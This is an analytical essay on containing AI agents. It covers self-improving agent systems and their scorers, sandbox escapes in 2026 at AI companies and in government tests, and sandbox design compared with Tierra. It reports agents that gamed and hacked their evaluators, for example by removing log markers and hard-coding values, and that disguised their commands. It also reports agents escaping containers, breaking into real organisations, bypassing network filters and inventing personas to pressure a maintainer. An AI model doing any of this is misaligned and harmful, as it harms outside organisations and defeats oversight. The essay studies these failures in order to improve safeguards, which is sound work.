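Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and gives it a tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. To make a new agent, the system picks a parent from an archive of all working agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

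A run of 80 steps took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, from 20 to 50 percent. Most of the changes were sensible engineering. For example, the first agent could only replace whole files, but some of its descendants could replace a few lines. Others tried a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt.

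Agents could change their own prompts, tools and ways of working, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and could not modify the host. The researchers monitored the changes, kept every version so they could return to an earlier one, and did not use the evolved agents on real software.

Two of the boundaries are less clear than this suggests. The agents' own code controlled calls to the language model, which ran on its provider's servers, so the sandbox needed some connection to those servers. The agents also needed some way to use the researchers' account. Zhang and colleagues promised to remove access keys from the logs before publishing them, which suggests they thought keys might appear there.

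The other unclear boundary, and the most important one in the design, is between the agent and its scorer. The researchers wrote in their ethics statement that they had restricted self-improvement to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". An evaluation harness is the code that runs the tests and records the score, so an agent that could edit it could change its own score. Elsewhere they describe changes only to the agent's own code, so the mention of harnesses may just be loose wording.

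### The agent that removed the markers

Language models sometimes invent tool results. A coding agent may report that all the tests passed, with realistic output, when it never ran them. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its own agents from doing this. The agent's program put special markers in its log when it used a tool, and a checker used those markers to detect invented results. The researchers hid the checker's code from the agent.

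One agent earned a high score without really fixing the fault. Against its instructions, it removed the markers that the checker needed to detect the inventions.

This was an evaluation exploit, not an escape, since the agent edited code it had permission to edit and affected nothing outside the sandbox. It is hard to tell from the change alone whether the model was trying to cheat in any meaningful sense, because programmers also delete odd-looking markers from logs for innocent reasons. Selection would have favoured the change either way, because it raised the score and the system measured nothing else.

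The researchers had protected the checker but not the evidence it relied on, which came from the agent's own editable code. The case is also evidence against their suggestion that self-improvement could produce safer and more transparent agents if the score rewarded those qualities. This was their first attempt at something of the kind. One of their ideas for future work was to include a part of the system that the agents could not modify, which would evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary.

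### Hyperagents can edit the improver

The next system from the same lead author, Jenny Zhang, made more of the program editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote a fixed procedure for choosing what each agent should work on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved that procedure into the program that the agents could rewrite. A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both. The meta agent's first instruction is to modify any part of the codebase.

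The old procedure showed a language model the benchmark's private tests along with the agent's logs, then asked for an improvement that was not specific to any one task. That request was the only safeguard against the tests shaping the proposal. In the new system, neither part of a hyperagent can see the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that this stops direct leaks but does not stop agents from gaming the tasks they train on.

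The hyperagents' code runs in containers made with Docker, the most common software for this purpose. The agents have a restricted workspace, limits on time, memory and computing power, and no general access to the internet. They can install common software packages from a mirror, a server that holds copies. This is a reasonable compromise, because programmers constantly need packages. But the agents can reach the mirror, so the sandbox's security depends partly on the mirror's security.

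The hyperagents evolved some features that weaken the older safeguards. The agents built a tool that tracked scores across generations and a memory file for lessons learned. In one note, they recorded that the latest version was accepting 94 percent of the research papers it reviewed, and attributed this to an earlier over-correction. Because later versions could read such notes, a time limit on each run does not limit what a line of agents can accumulate over many runs.

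The skill of improving also carried over to new tasks. Meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots then produced good graders of mathematical proofs. After 50 steps, the best of these graders typically agreed with the experts' marks 63 percent of the time, while the original meta agent typically made no progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper had listed the system's narrow task, improving at coding benchmarks, among its safeguards, but this result suggests that a system given a narrow task can still develop abilities that carry over to other tasks.

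The evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of steps all stayed fixed, as did the way parents were chosen in the main experiments. But the agents could edit their own logging. The researchers recorded every prompt, tool call and code change, and published the records. Those records are trustworthy if something outside the agent made them, but if they depended on the agent's own logging code, a later version could remove them, as an earlier version removed the markers.

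### How an exploit spreads through the archive

In *Hyperagents*, the rule for choosing parents gives a successful exploit a large advantage. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10d)) divided by one plus the number of working children it already has, where d is the agent's score minus the average of the three best scores in the archive.

Suppose several honest agents score 0.5 and none has children. One agent then finds an exploit and scores 1.0. The average of the top three rises to 0.67, so the exploiting agent gets a weight of 0.97 and each honest agent gets 0.16. The exploiting agent is then six times as likely to become a parent as any honest agent. Dividing its weight by its number of children would cancel this advantage after about five children, but they would probably have inherited the exploit and its high score.

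The archive also preserves honest agents, because every agent keeps some chance of being selected. People can remove an exploiter if they notice it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may come to change faster than people can check them.

In a side experiment, the researchers also let the agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents. The newest agent in the archive chose the parents each time. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a sensible rule that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing neglected ones, although the results were no better than with the human-written rule. The experiment caused no harm, but even a bad agent could control which agents reproduced next if it was the newest.

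### The Infinity Machine's fixed core

In *Infinity Machine*, the independent researcher Harish Ganesan (2026) describes a system with a stricter limit on what agents may edit. He used it in October 2026 on open problems in mathematics, quantum computing, astronomy and other fields. The system has an editable part, which holds the agents' prompts, tools, notes and improvement procedure, and a fixed core that he calls the kernel (it is not part of the operating system). His rule is that agents may edit anything they have a legitimate reason to change, but nothing that would let them change their own grades.

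For each attempt at a problem, an agent gets a fresh sandbox, the problem's public description, an earlier solution and up to about an hour. The core then scores the agent's work in a different sandbox. Where possible, it gives two scores. The agent can see the public score and try to improve it, but the private score, which is based on hidden data, is the one that counts. The core also keeps its own record of the tools the agent used instead of relying on the agent's account.

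Credentials never enter the sandbox, and the network is normally off, so calls to the language model must come from outside. This is cleaner than having the agent's own code make them.

A proposed change to the editable part must pass automatic checks. It may touch at most 12 files and may not alter any byte of the core. On two sets of test tasks, its score may not drop by more than 0.03, and its cost may not exceed 1.5 times that of the current version. If a score rises by more than 0.3, a person must review the change. This is a sensible use of human attention because a sudden large gain is often the first sign of an exploit.

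In a fully automatic mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the program that scores the answers. Ganesan normally requires a person to approve such a program. In this mode, the core first runs it on cases with known answers, and then another agent tries to fool it. After the search, a third agent that has never seen the scoring program checks the winning answer.

Agents have network access while they choose and audit a problem, because they need to read the literature. Ganesan says that they cannot publish anything and that he took every outside action himself. Without credentials, they could not have posted under his name. But a program that can request any web page can also send data out in the request, unless something filters the traffic.

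The three systems' rules compare as follows:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can modify | Their own prompts, tools and workflow | The same, and the procedure for making improvements | Prompts, tools, notes and the improvement procedure, if the core accepts the change |
| Inside the sandbox | The agents and their self-modification | Code that the agents write | The agents' work; scoring runs in a separate sandbox |
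| Outside the agents' control | Language model, archive, choice of parents | Language model, evaluator, task data, usually choice of parents | Language model, scorers, private data, credentials, archive, budget |
| Network | Limited | No general access, but a mirror of software packages | Off, except when choosing and auditing problems |
| Files | No changes to the host | Restricted workspace | System files read-only; private data absent |
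| Time | Strict limit on each execution | Limit on each step | About an hour for each attempt |
| Spending | Bounded by the number of steps | Bounded by the number of steps and their time limits | $4 for each attempt by default, and a budget for each session |
| Logs | Every version of the code, with its scores | Prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures | Tool calls, which the core records, and the agents' notebooks |
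| People | Monitor changes | Oversee experiments | Review unusually large gains; approve new scorers outside automatic mode |

### Agents kept beating the scorers

Even with these rules, agents exploited Ganesan's scorers four times, usually within one round. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers, measured by the number of learned values. An earlier attempt had legitimately reached five. The next agents reported a network with one after two and a half minutes' work, but they had written the other four values into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count.

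Two more cases came from a search for planets in telescope data. A planet that crosses in front of its star causes a small dip in the star's light. The first version of the scorer accepted dips of 500 to 1,200 percent, although a dip cannot exceed 100 percent. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent worked out that the new version limited credit for common discoveries but not for dips that appeared only once, and submitted 240 of those. In the remaining case, on a quantum code, a formula for partial credit gave an unfinished answer more points than a correct one.

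In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole, one in its notebook and the others when asked what a reviewer might object to. Ganesan recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect exploits. This is good advice, but it works only as long as agents write down what they are doing, and a system that penalised them for such admissions would soon select for agents that don't make them.

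His stricter defence was the private score, which helps only if it is well designed. Two of his private scorers could be exploited for a full round before he fixed them.

One failure involved no exploit. In an automatic run, the agents looked for a shorter sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task set the scoring scale backwards, so a network of 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.36. The checks on known answers missed the mistake because they tested only whether the program accepted the right networks, not how it ranked them. The auditing agent misread the scale, and the agent that wrote the final report noticed an inconsistency but not its cause. The mistake did no damage because no agent found a network of 179, but if one had, the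 system would have left it in the archive and reported a worse network.

### Which safeguards did anyone test?

The best evidence concerns the scoring programs. In Ganesan's automatic runs, auditing agents wrote 85 files designed to fool these programs, with tricks such as digits from other alphabets and values that are not numbers. The programs rejected all 85. An auditor also found that the record in one task was out of date, which stopped the system from announcing an already public result as a discovery.

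Five attempts also hit the spending limit, which Ganesan added after one agent spent $7.15 in 40 minutes. The limit is approximate because the core checks the total before each call to the language model, so the last call can go over.

The Infinity Machine's safeguards on self-modification have been used much less. In these experiments they were applied to only one proposed change, a set of four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from its own past runs. The change raised the score slightly, from 0.927 to 0.944, but doubled the cost, so the core rejected it. All the discoveries therefore came from agents with their original settings. Ganesan says he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself, so there is also little evidence about how well the core would contain a version that did.

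The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents did modify themselves many times, so their sandboxes had a more relevant test. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no harmful or malicious behaviour. It evidently does not count the removal of the markers as harmful, and that exploit did stay inside the sandbox. The researchers discovered it by reviewing the agents' changes, so this safeguard has worked at least once.

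The papers describe containers, network rules and time limits, but none reports hiring an attacker, or setting an agent, to try to break out of the sandbox. Ganesan saw no agent try to escape or read hidden data. However, unlike the researchers behind STOP, an earlier self-improving program, he did not search the agents' records systematically. He calls his result "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate". Even a thorough search that found nothing would not have shown that the true rate was zero. He recorded 131 attempts, and by the same statistical rule that applied to Ray's tests, a true rate of about 2 percent per attempt could have produced no incidents.

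Ordinary accidents did get through. Two jobs that started in the same second shared a directory meant for only one of them, because the system named each directory after the time. Another session failed when the host ran short of memory. If the agents' search programs had used up that memory, this was a small escape, because a sandbox is meant to stop the programs inside it from exhausting the host's resources.

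### Is a sandbox enough?

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper argued that its work stayed "within safe research boundaries" because the language models of the day were limited and the sandbox worked. Only the sandbox is a lasting reason, since an argument that depends on weak models has to be reassessed with every new model. The paper's agents modified themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Ganesan's agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and could work alone for up to an hour, writing their own fast search programs in C.

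*Hyperagents* also expresses less confidence in the sandbox. It says such safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable. Ganesan worried more about his own mistakes. He thought the main remaining risk was in the software around the agents, especially the scorers he had written.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended systems bring different kinds of risk from an AI with a fixed task, because they keep changing after their designers have finished with them. People may become unable to predict what a system will do, its aims may drift away from theirs, and it may become harder to control. Sheth and colleagues think that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to address these risks on their own, and that researchers must address them before anyone deploys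 such systems on a large scale.

The two sides are closer than that title suggests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* both cite an earlier version of the paper in their discussions of risk, and none of the three systems was deployed at large scale. The two sides disagree mainly about how much reassurance to take from careful experiments.

Sheth and colleagues rightly point out that a sandbox limits the effects of an agent's behaviour but does not make that behaviour more predictable or closer to what people wanted. The agent that removed the markers never threatened the host, but it would have been no more honest after its release. People will want to release such agents, because a coding agent is useful only if it can change real software. Once an agent is outside the sandbox, people can rely only on what the evaluation established about it.

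The evidence from these systems is mixed on Sheth and colleagues' prediction that existing frameworks will fall short. Ordinary engineering helped a good deal. Ganesan's separation of agents from scorers removes the weakness behind the marker exploit, and keeping every version lets people undo a bad change once they find it. But Ganesan had to keep repairing scorers after agents had exploited them, which supports the prediction. Learning of a fault this way is tolerable when the result is a false planet, but it would be a poor approach for an agent that looks after a hospital's computers.

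The code for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for Hyperagents is public, so anyone can run either system with a stronger model and weaker safeguards. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper discourages people from running the system without a sandbox and promises to include one by default, but users can turn it off.

The disagreement is sharpest over where the fixed boundary should lie in future. *Hyperagents* keeps the evaluator and the choice of parents fixed, partly for safety, but describes this as a limitation to overcome. It proposes letting a system modify progressively more of itself, "down to its execution environment and eventually its hardware". The execution environment includes the sandbox, so an agent that could edit it could change the rules on network access, time and files as part of improving itself. If having more of each raised its score, the agent would be rewarded for relaxing those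 rules.

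## Have the sandboxes around today's AI agents held?

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' agents in training or security tests, and their containment record this year was much worse than that of open-endedness experiments. Those experiments offer little evidence beyond Ganesan's remark that he saw no agent of the Infinity Machine try to get out, just as Ray recorded no organism running outside Tierra.

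We can't use the record of these agents to estimate how often open-ended systems would escape. Many of the agents were told to break into a computer, unlike an agent that designs sorting networks, and the companies had often switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The companies also ran far more agents than open-ended experiments do. But the enclosures were similar, using containers, network rules and a mirror for software packages. The training is also somewhat like evolution, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, so it may keep using a trick that worked once.

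### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, and the agent has to exploit that weakness to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

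OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe the intended boundary. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a container without direct internet access. It could get software from a package service inside OpenAI's network, which downloaded common packages and passed them on. The mirror in *Hyperagents* does the same job.

The boundary failed at that service. Agents found they could leave one another messages through it without hacking. They then found previously unknown faults in the service and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

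Agents also broke out of their containers. According to OpenAI, on 9 July two agents separately took full control of the hardware virtual machines in which their sandboxes ran. One then tried to reach the internet from there, but the network controls blocked it until it went through the package service. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine beneath it. The same day, in a separate test run, agents built on a different internal model gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, helped by material that earlier agents had left behind.

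OpenAI invited a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

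Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so escaping the sandbox and breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

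### Two months of warnings

The trouble had started in ordinary training, before anyone asked these agents to attack anything. In May one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on links it could not open, so it tried to reach them through the package service. Another agent needed a missing file and left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining access it should not have had.

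On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the package service went down because the agents had overloaded it. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found a new route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI largely concedes this.

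The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected a problem on 19 July, in its internal systems. The companies connected the two incidents the next day, when credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

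OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident.

In response, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment and required a small hardware virtual machine around every such workload. It added two separate layers of network control for risky work, and it now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. When an alert is of the most severe kind, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

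### Accident or habit?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. The figures support the first of these causes. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's own review found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent broke into the place that held the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program and received a high reward. Fortune (2026) described the July attack as an extended form of this familiar problem, reward hacking, which seems more accurate.

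That does not make the agents malicious. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A few agents that found the message board declined to take part.

METR's review is the best outside check on all this, but it was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they did not verify OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR says are often unreliable.

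The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered the record of what they did, which matters for containment. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but if they aren't, some of the evidence about what these agents did came from the agents themselves.

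### The test range with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected. All six runs involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests.

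The models were supposed to run in a simulated network with no internet access, and Anthropic told them so in the prompt. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access and had no barrier to break through. Anthropic says that none of them deliberately tried to escape. The incidents were still escapes, because the sandbox should have kept the models' actions off real systems.

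In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

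The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, so the connection had been open for about three months without anybody at Anthropic or Irregular knowing. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. The six runs don't give a failure rate for the sandbox, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had the open connection.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what people want. This is plainly right about the enclosure but only partly right about the models. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and kept going. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that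 its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the research model was its newest, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside vendors. It also concedes that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

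OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular, again because a fictional target had the same name as the site. Irregular's mistake had therefore let models from two companies out of their sandboxes.

### The September training run

The next incident, on 20 September, began with a task that did not involve hacking. An OpenAI agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of internet sites. It used this gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Most contained clues from the task, but four asked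 for ways to reach more of the web.

Monitoring worked much better this time. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person was looking at it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August, they missed the limit by about two hours.

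OpenAI looked further and found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. Its monitoring had rated some of these cases as less serious than they were. In some, the monitoring had treated the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had already left the sandbox.

OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted lookups to an approved list. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and run more attacks on its own system. It will not resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had already penalised what the agent did.

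Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls the incident less severe than earlier ones, which is fair because nobody has reported that this agent broke into anything. It is still discouraging that an agent with a search task got past network controls OpenAI had spent two months tightening.

### What let the agents through

| Incident | Cause, as far as the reports allow | Time from crossing to discovery |
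|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July tests | Misuse of a permitted connection to the package service, then faults in that service | 11 days from the first internet access in July to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | About three months in the earliest case |
| OpenAI's September training run | A gap in the network filter, which OpenAI did not know was open | About 15 minutes |

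The September case could fit either of two categories. Like the open connection at Irregular, the gap was already there, and the agent could use it without breaking any software. But the agent had to search for an indirect route around a filter that blocked the direct one, so the case could also reasonably be called a fault in the enclosure.

Other cases are described in too little detail to classify. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. One agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government a month later.

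This evidence depends on what companies look for and choose to publish. An outside expert told Scientific American that some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies.

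### When the internet was on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. It deliberately gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs and states that no model escaped its sandbox. Because the models already had internet access, the test measures what agents do with that access and can't show whether a sandbox that blocked it would have held.

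Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left on public sites. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left publicly visible.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts when somebody challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

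AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

AISI got credit for publishing some of its prompts, but it also drew criticism. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions critics who thought the models obviously should not have had access to the open internet, and others who objected to calling them "rogue" for hacking in a hacking test. The objection to "rogue" is partly fair, because AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not succeed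 within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that the outsiders were real people.

AISI ran the agents inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's internal systems. This is weak evidence that the virtual machines were secure, since the agents already had internet access and so had little reason to try.

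## Which parts of the Tierra argument apply to today's sandboxes?

Tierra's language had no instruction for opening a file or contacting a computer of the program's choice. An agent's Python program can try to do both, so the sandbox has to block it. Most of the other differences between the two cases follow from this one.

| Question | Network Tierra | Sandboxes around today's agents | Does Ray's reasoning carry over? |
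|---|---|---|---|
| Would the enclosed code run elsewhere? | Only where somebody had installed a Tierra interpreter | On most computers with Python or the same type of processor | No |
| Which software must be free of serious faults? | One C program, with the host's memory protection behind it | A kernel or hypervisor, simulated devices, the network filter, and any service the agent may use | Yes, but usually with far more software to get right |
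| What can the code learn about its surroundings? | A few numbers that Tierra supplied | Files, error messages and network replies, which the model can interpret | No |
| Does anything inside search for a way out? | No. Mutation was random, and leaving brought no offspring | Sometimes, especially when an agent can't finish its task | No |
| What leaves with permission? | Organisms and TPing records, to other Tierra servers | Requests to approved services, and finished code that people run | Only for the requests |
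| Who configures it? | Ray's group, which wrote most of the rules into the program | Each laboratory, contractor or user | Hardly at all |

### Two programs on an unprotected computer

The 1990 ancestor's code includes the byte 3, which is Tierra's instruction for shifting a number to the left. A random mutation that flips one of the five bits Tierra uses turns this byte into 1, 2, 7, 11 or 19, each of which is another Tierran instruction. Suppose somebody copies the mutated 80-byte program to a laptop without Tierra and tries to run it.

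Nothing happens. Before Windows or Linux treats a file as a native program, it looks for a marker at the start, which begins with the byte 77 on Windows and 127 on Linux. Tierra's 32 instructions are the numbers 0 to 31, and mutation only exchanges one of these for another, so it can never produce either marker. The file can't turn into a working script either. In a text file those numbers stand for tabs, line breaks and similar marks, never for a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. (A DOS machine in 1990 would have run any file whose name ended in .COM without looking for a marker, and would most probably have crashed.)

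Suppose an agent in a container writes a ten-line Python program that adds a note to a file and then requests a page from a website. In the sandbox, the file is in the agent's workspace and the network filter blocks the request. If the program reaches a laptop that has Python and somebody runs it, the same code writes to the user's disk and sends the request, because only the sandbox restricted it.

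The program may still fail if the laptop lacks Python or a library it needs. But the recipient can install what's missing in a few minutes, whereas the Tierran program needs a whole interpreter.

Ray was right that a file is only data until something runs it, and copying a Tierra program or an agent's code doesn't start it. But people have a good reason to run an agent's code, since code is usually what they wanted from the agent. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on fifteen real systems in about an hour.

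Agents are harder to copy in working form than the programs they write. A copy of a Darwin Gödel Machine agent would start on a laptop, but it could do very little without an account to pay for its calls to the language model. This is probably the nearest modern equivalent of Ray's claim that an organism is useless without Tierra. The comparison fails if the copy includes a working access key or if anyone can download the model.

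### Would an invented language help?

Researchers could go back to Ray's method and let agents write only in a language that no ordinary computer runs, as Kumar and colleagues did with Core War. A program that leaked would do nothing on a laptop, and inside the sandbox it could not open files. This would also protect against some mistakes in the sandbox's settings, since a Core War program has no way to use an internet connection that somebody left open.

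The main drawback is reduced usefulness. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five language models on the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight commands, and in another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11 percent in the strange languages, even with the documentation and, in some trials, the chance to revise its programs after seeing the errors.

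A sensible invented language would be less of a handicap than a deliberately awkward one. Ray didn't mean his to be awkward, and selection can make up for a poor start, as it did in Core War. But a Core War program only has to fight other Core War programs, while a coding agent has to repair software written in Python or C. Somebody would have to translate a repair written in an invented language, and the translated code could then run anywhere, like the organisms Ray planned to export.

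Agents have since become much better at strange languages, but their method exposes a worse problem with the remedy. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) reports tests of six coding agents on four of the same languages, this time with the ability to edit files and run shell commands. The strongest agent finished 88.4 percentage points ahead of the weakest, so it must have solved at least 88.4% of the problems. The successful agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated code in the strange languages, rather than writing that code by hand.

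An invented language limits only the programs written in it, not the shell where the agent writes its Python. An agent trying to reach something outside would use the shell. Taking the shell away would confine the agent but also bring back much of the loss that Sharma and Chopra measured. An agent that kept its shell could also write a new interpreter for the language, as Simon Fraser did for Tierra, and so undo the protection for other computers.

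*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic version of the idea. Agents wrote in a form of Scala, a practical general-purpose language, in which code can use a file or the network only through a variable that represents permission to do so. Without that variable, the compiler rejects the attempt. The researchers found no significant loss in task performance.

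This recovers some of what Ray gained by leaving out a file instruction, but not his protection for outside computers, because Scala runs on ordinary machines. It also works only if the agent has no other route, such as an unrestricted shell, and people grant permissions wisely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about safer languages in general, which prevent many memory faults but not bad decisions about what to authorise.

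### How much software has to be right?

Ray needed one C program to be free of serious faults, and the computer it simulated was tiny. In Ray's listing of the original code, an organism's processor consists of seventeen values: four registers, a flag, an instruction pointer, a ten-slot stack and a pointer to the stack. Virtual Life's *Tierra.doc* (1998), the manual for a later version, names eight programmers and says that Ray wrote most of the code. The system's small size didn't prevent the crashes of May 1996, but it presumably helped the group fix them quickly.

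*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, classifies enclosures by where the boundary lies. Tierra would belong with language runtimes such as Java's, and containers with enclosures that share the host's kernel.

Sharing a kernel is the weakest arrangement in common use. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. gVisor slows programs somewhat but puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. A hardware virtual machine isolates programs more strongly, though how strongly depends partly on how many devices it simulates. General-purpose hypervisors can simulate many, while Firecracker, which Amazon built to run many small workloads side by side, simulates only a few. It therefore has fewer places where a fault could occur.

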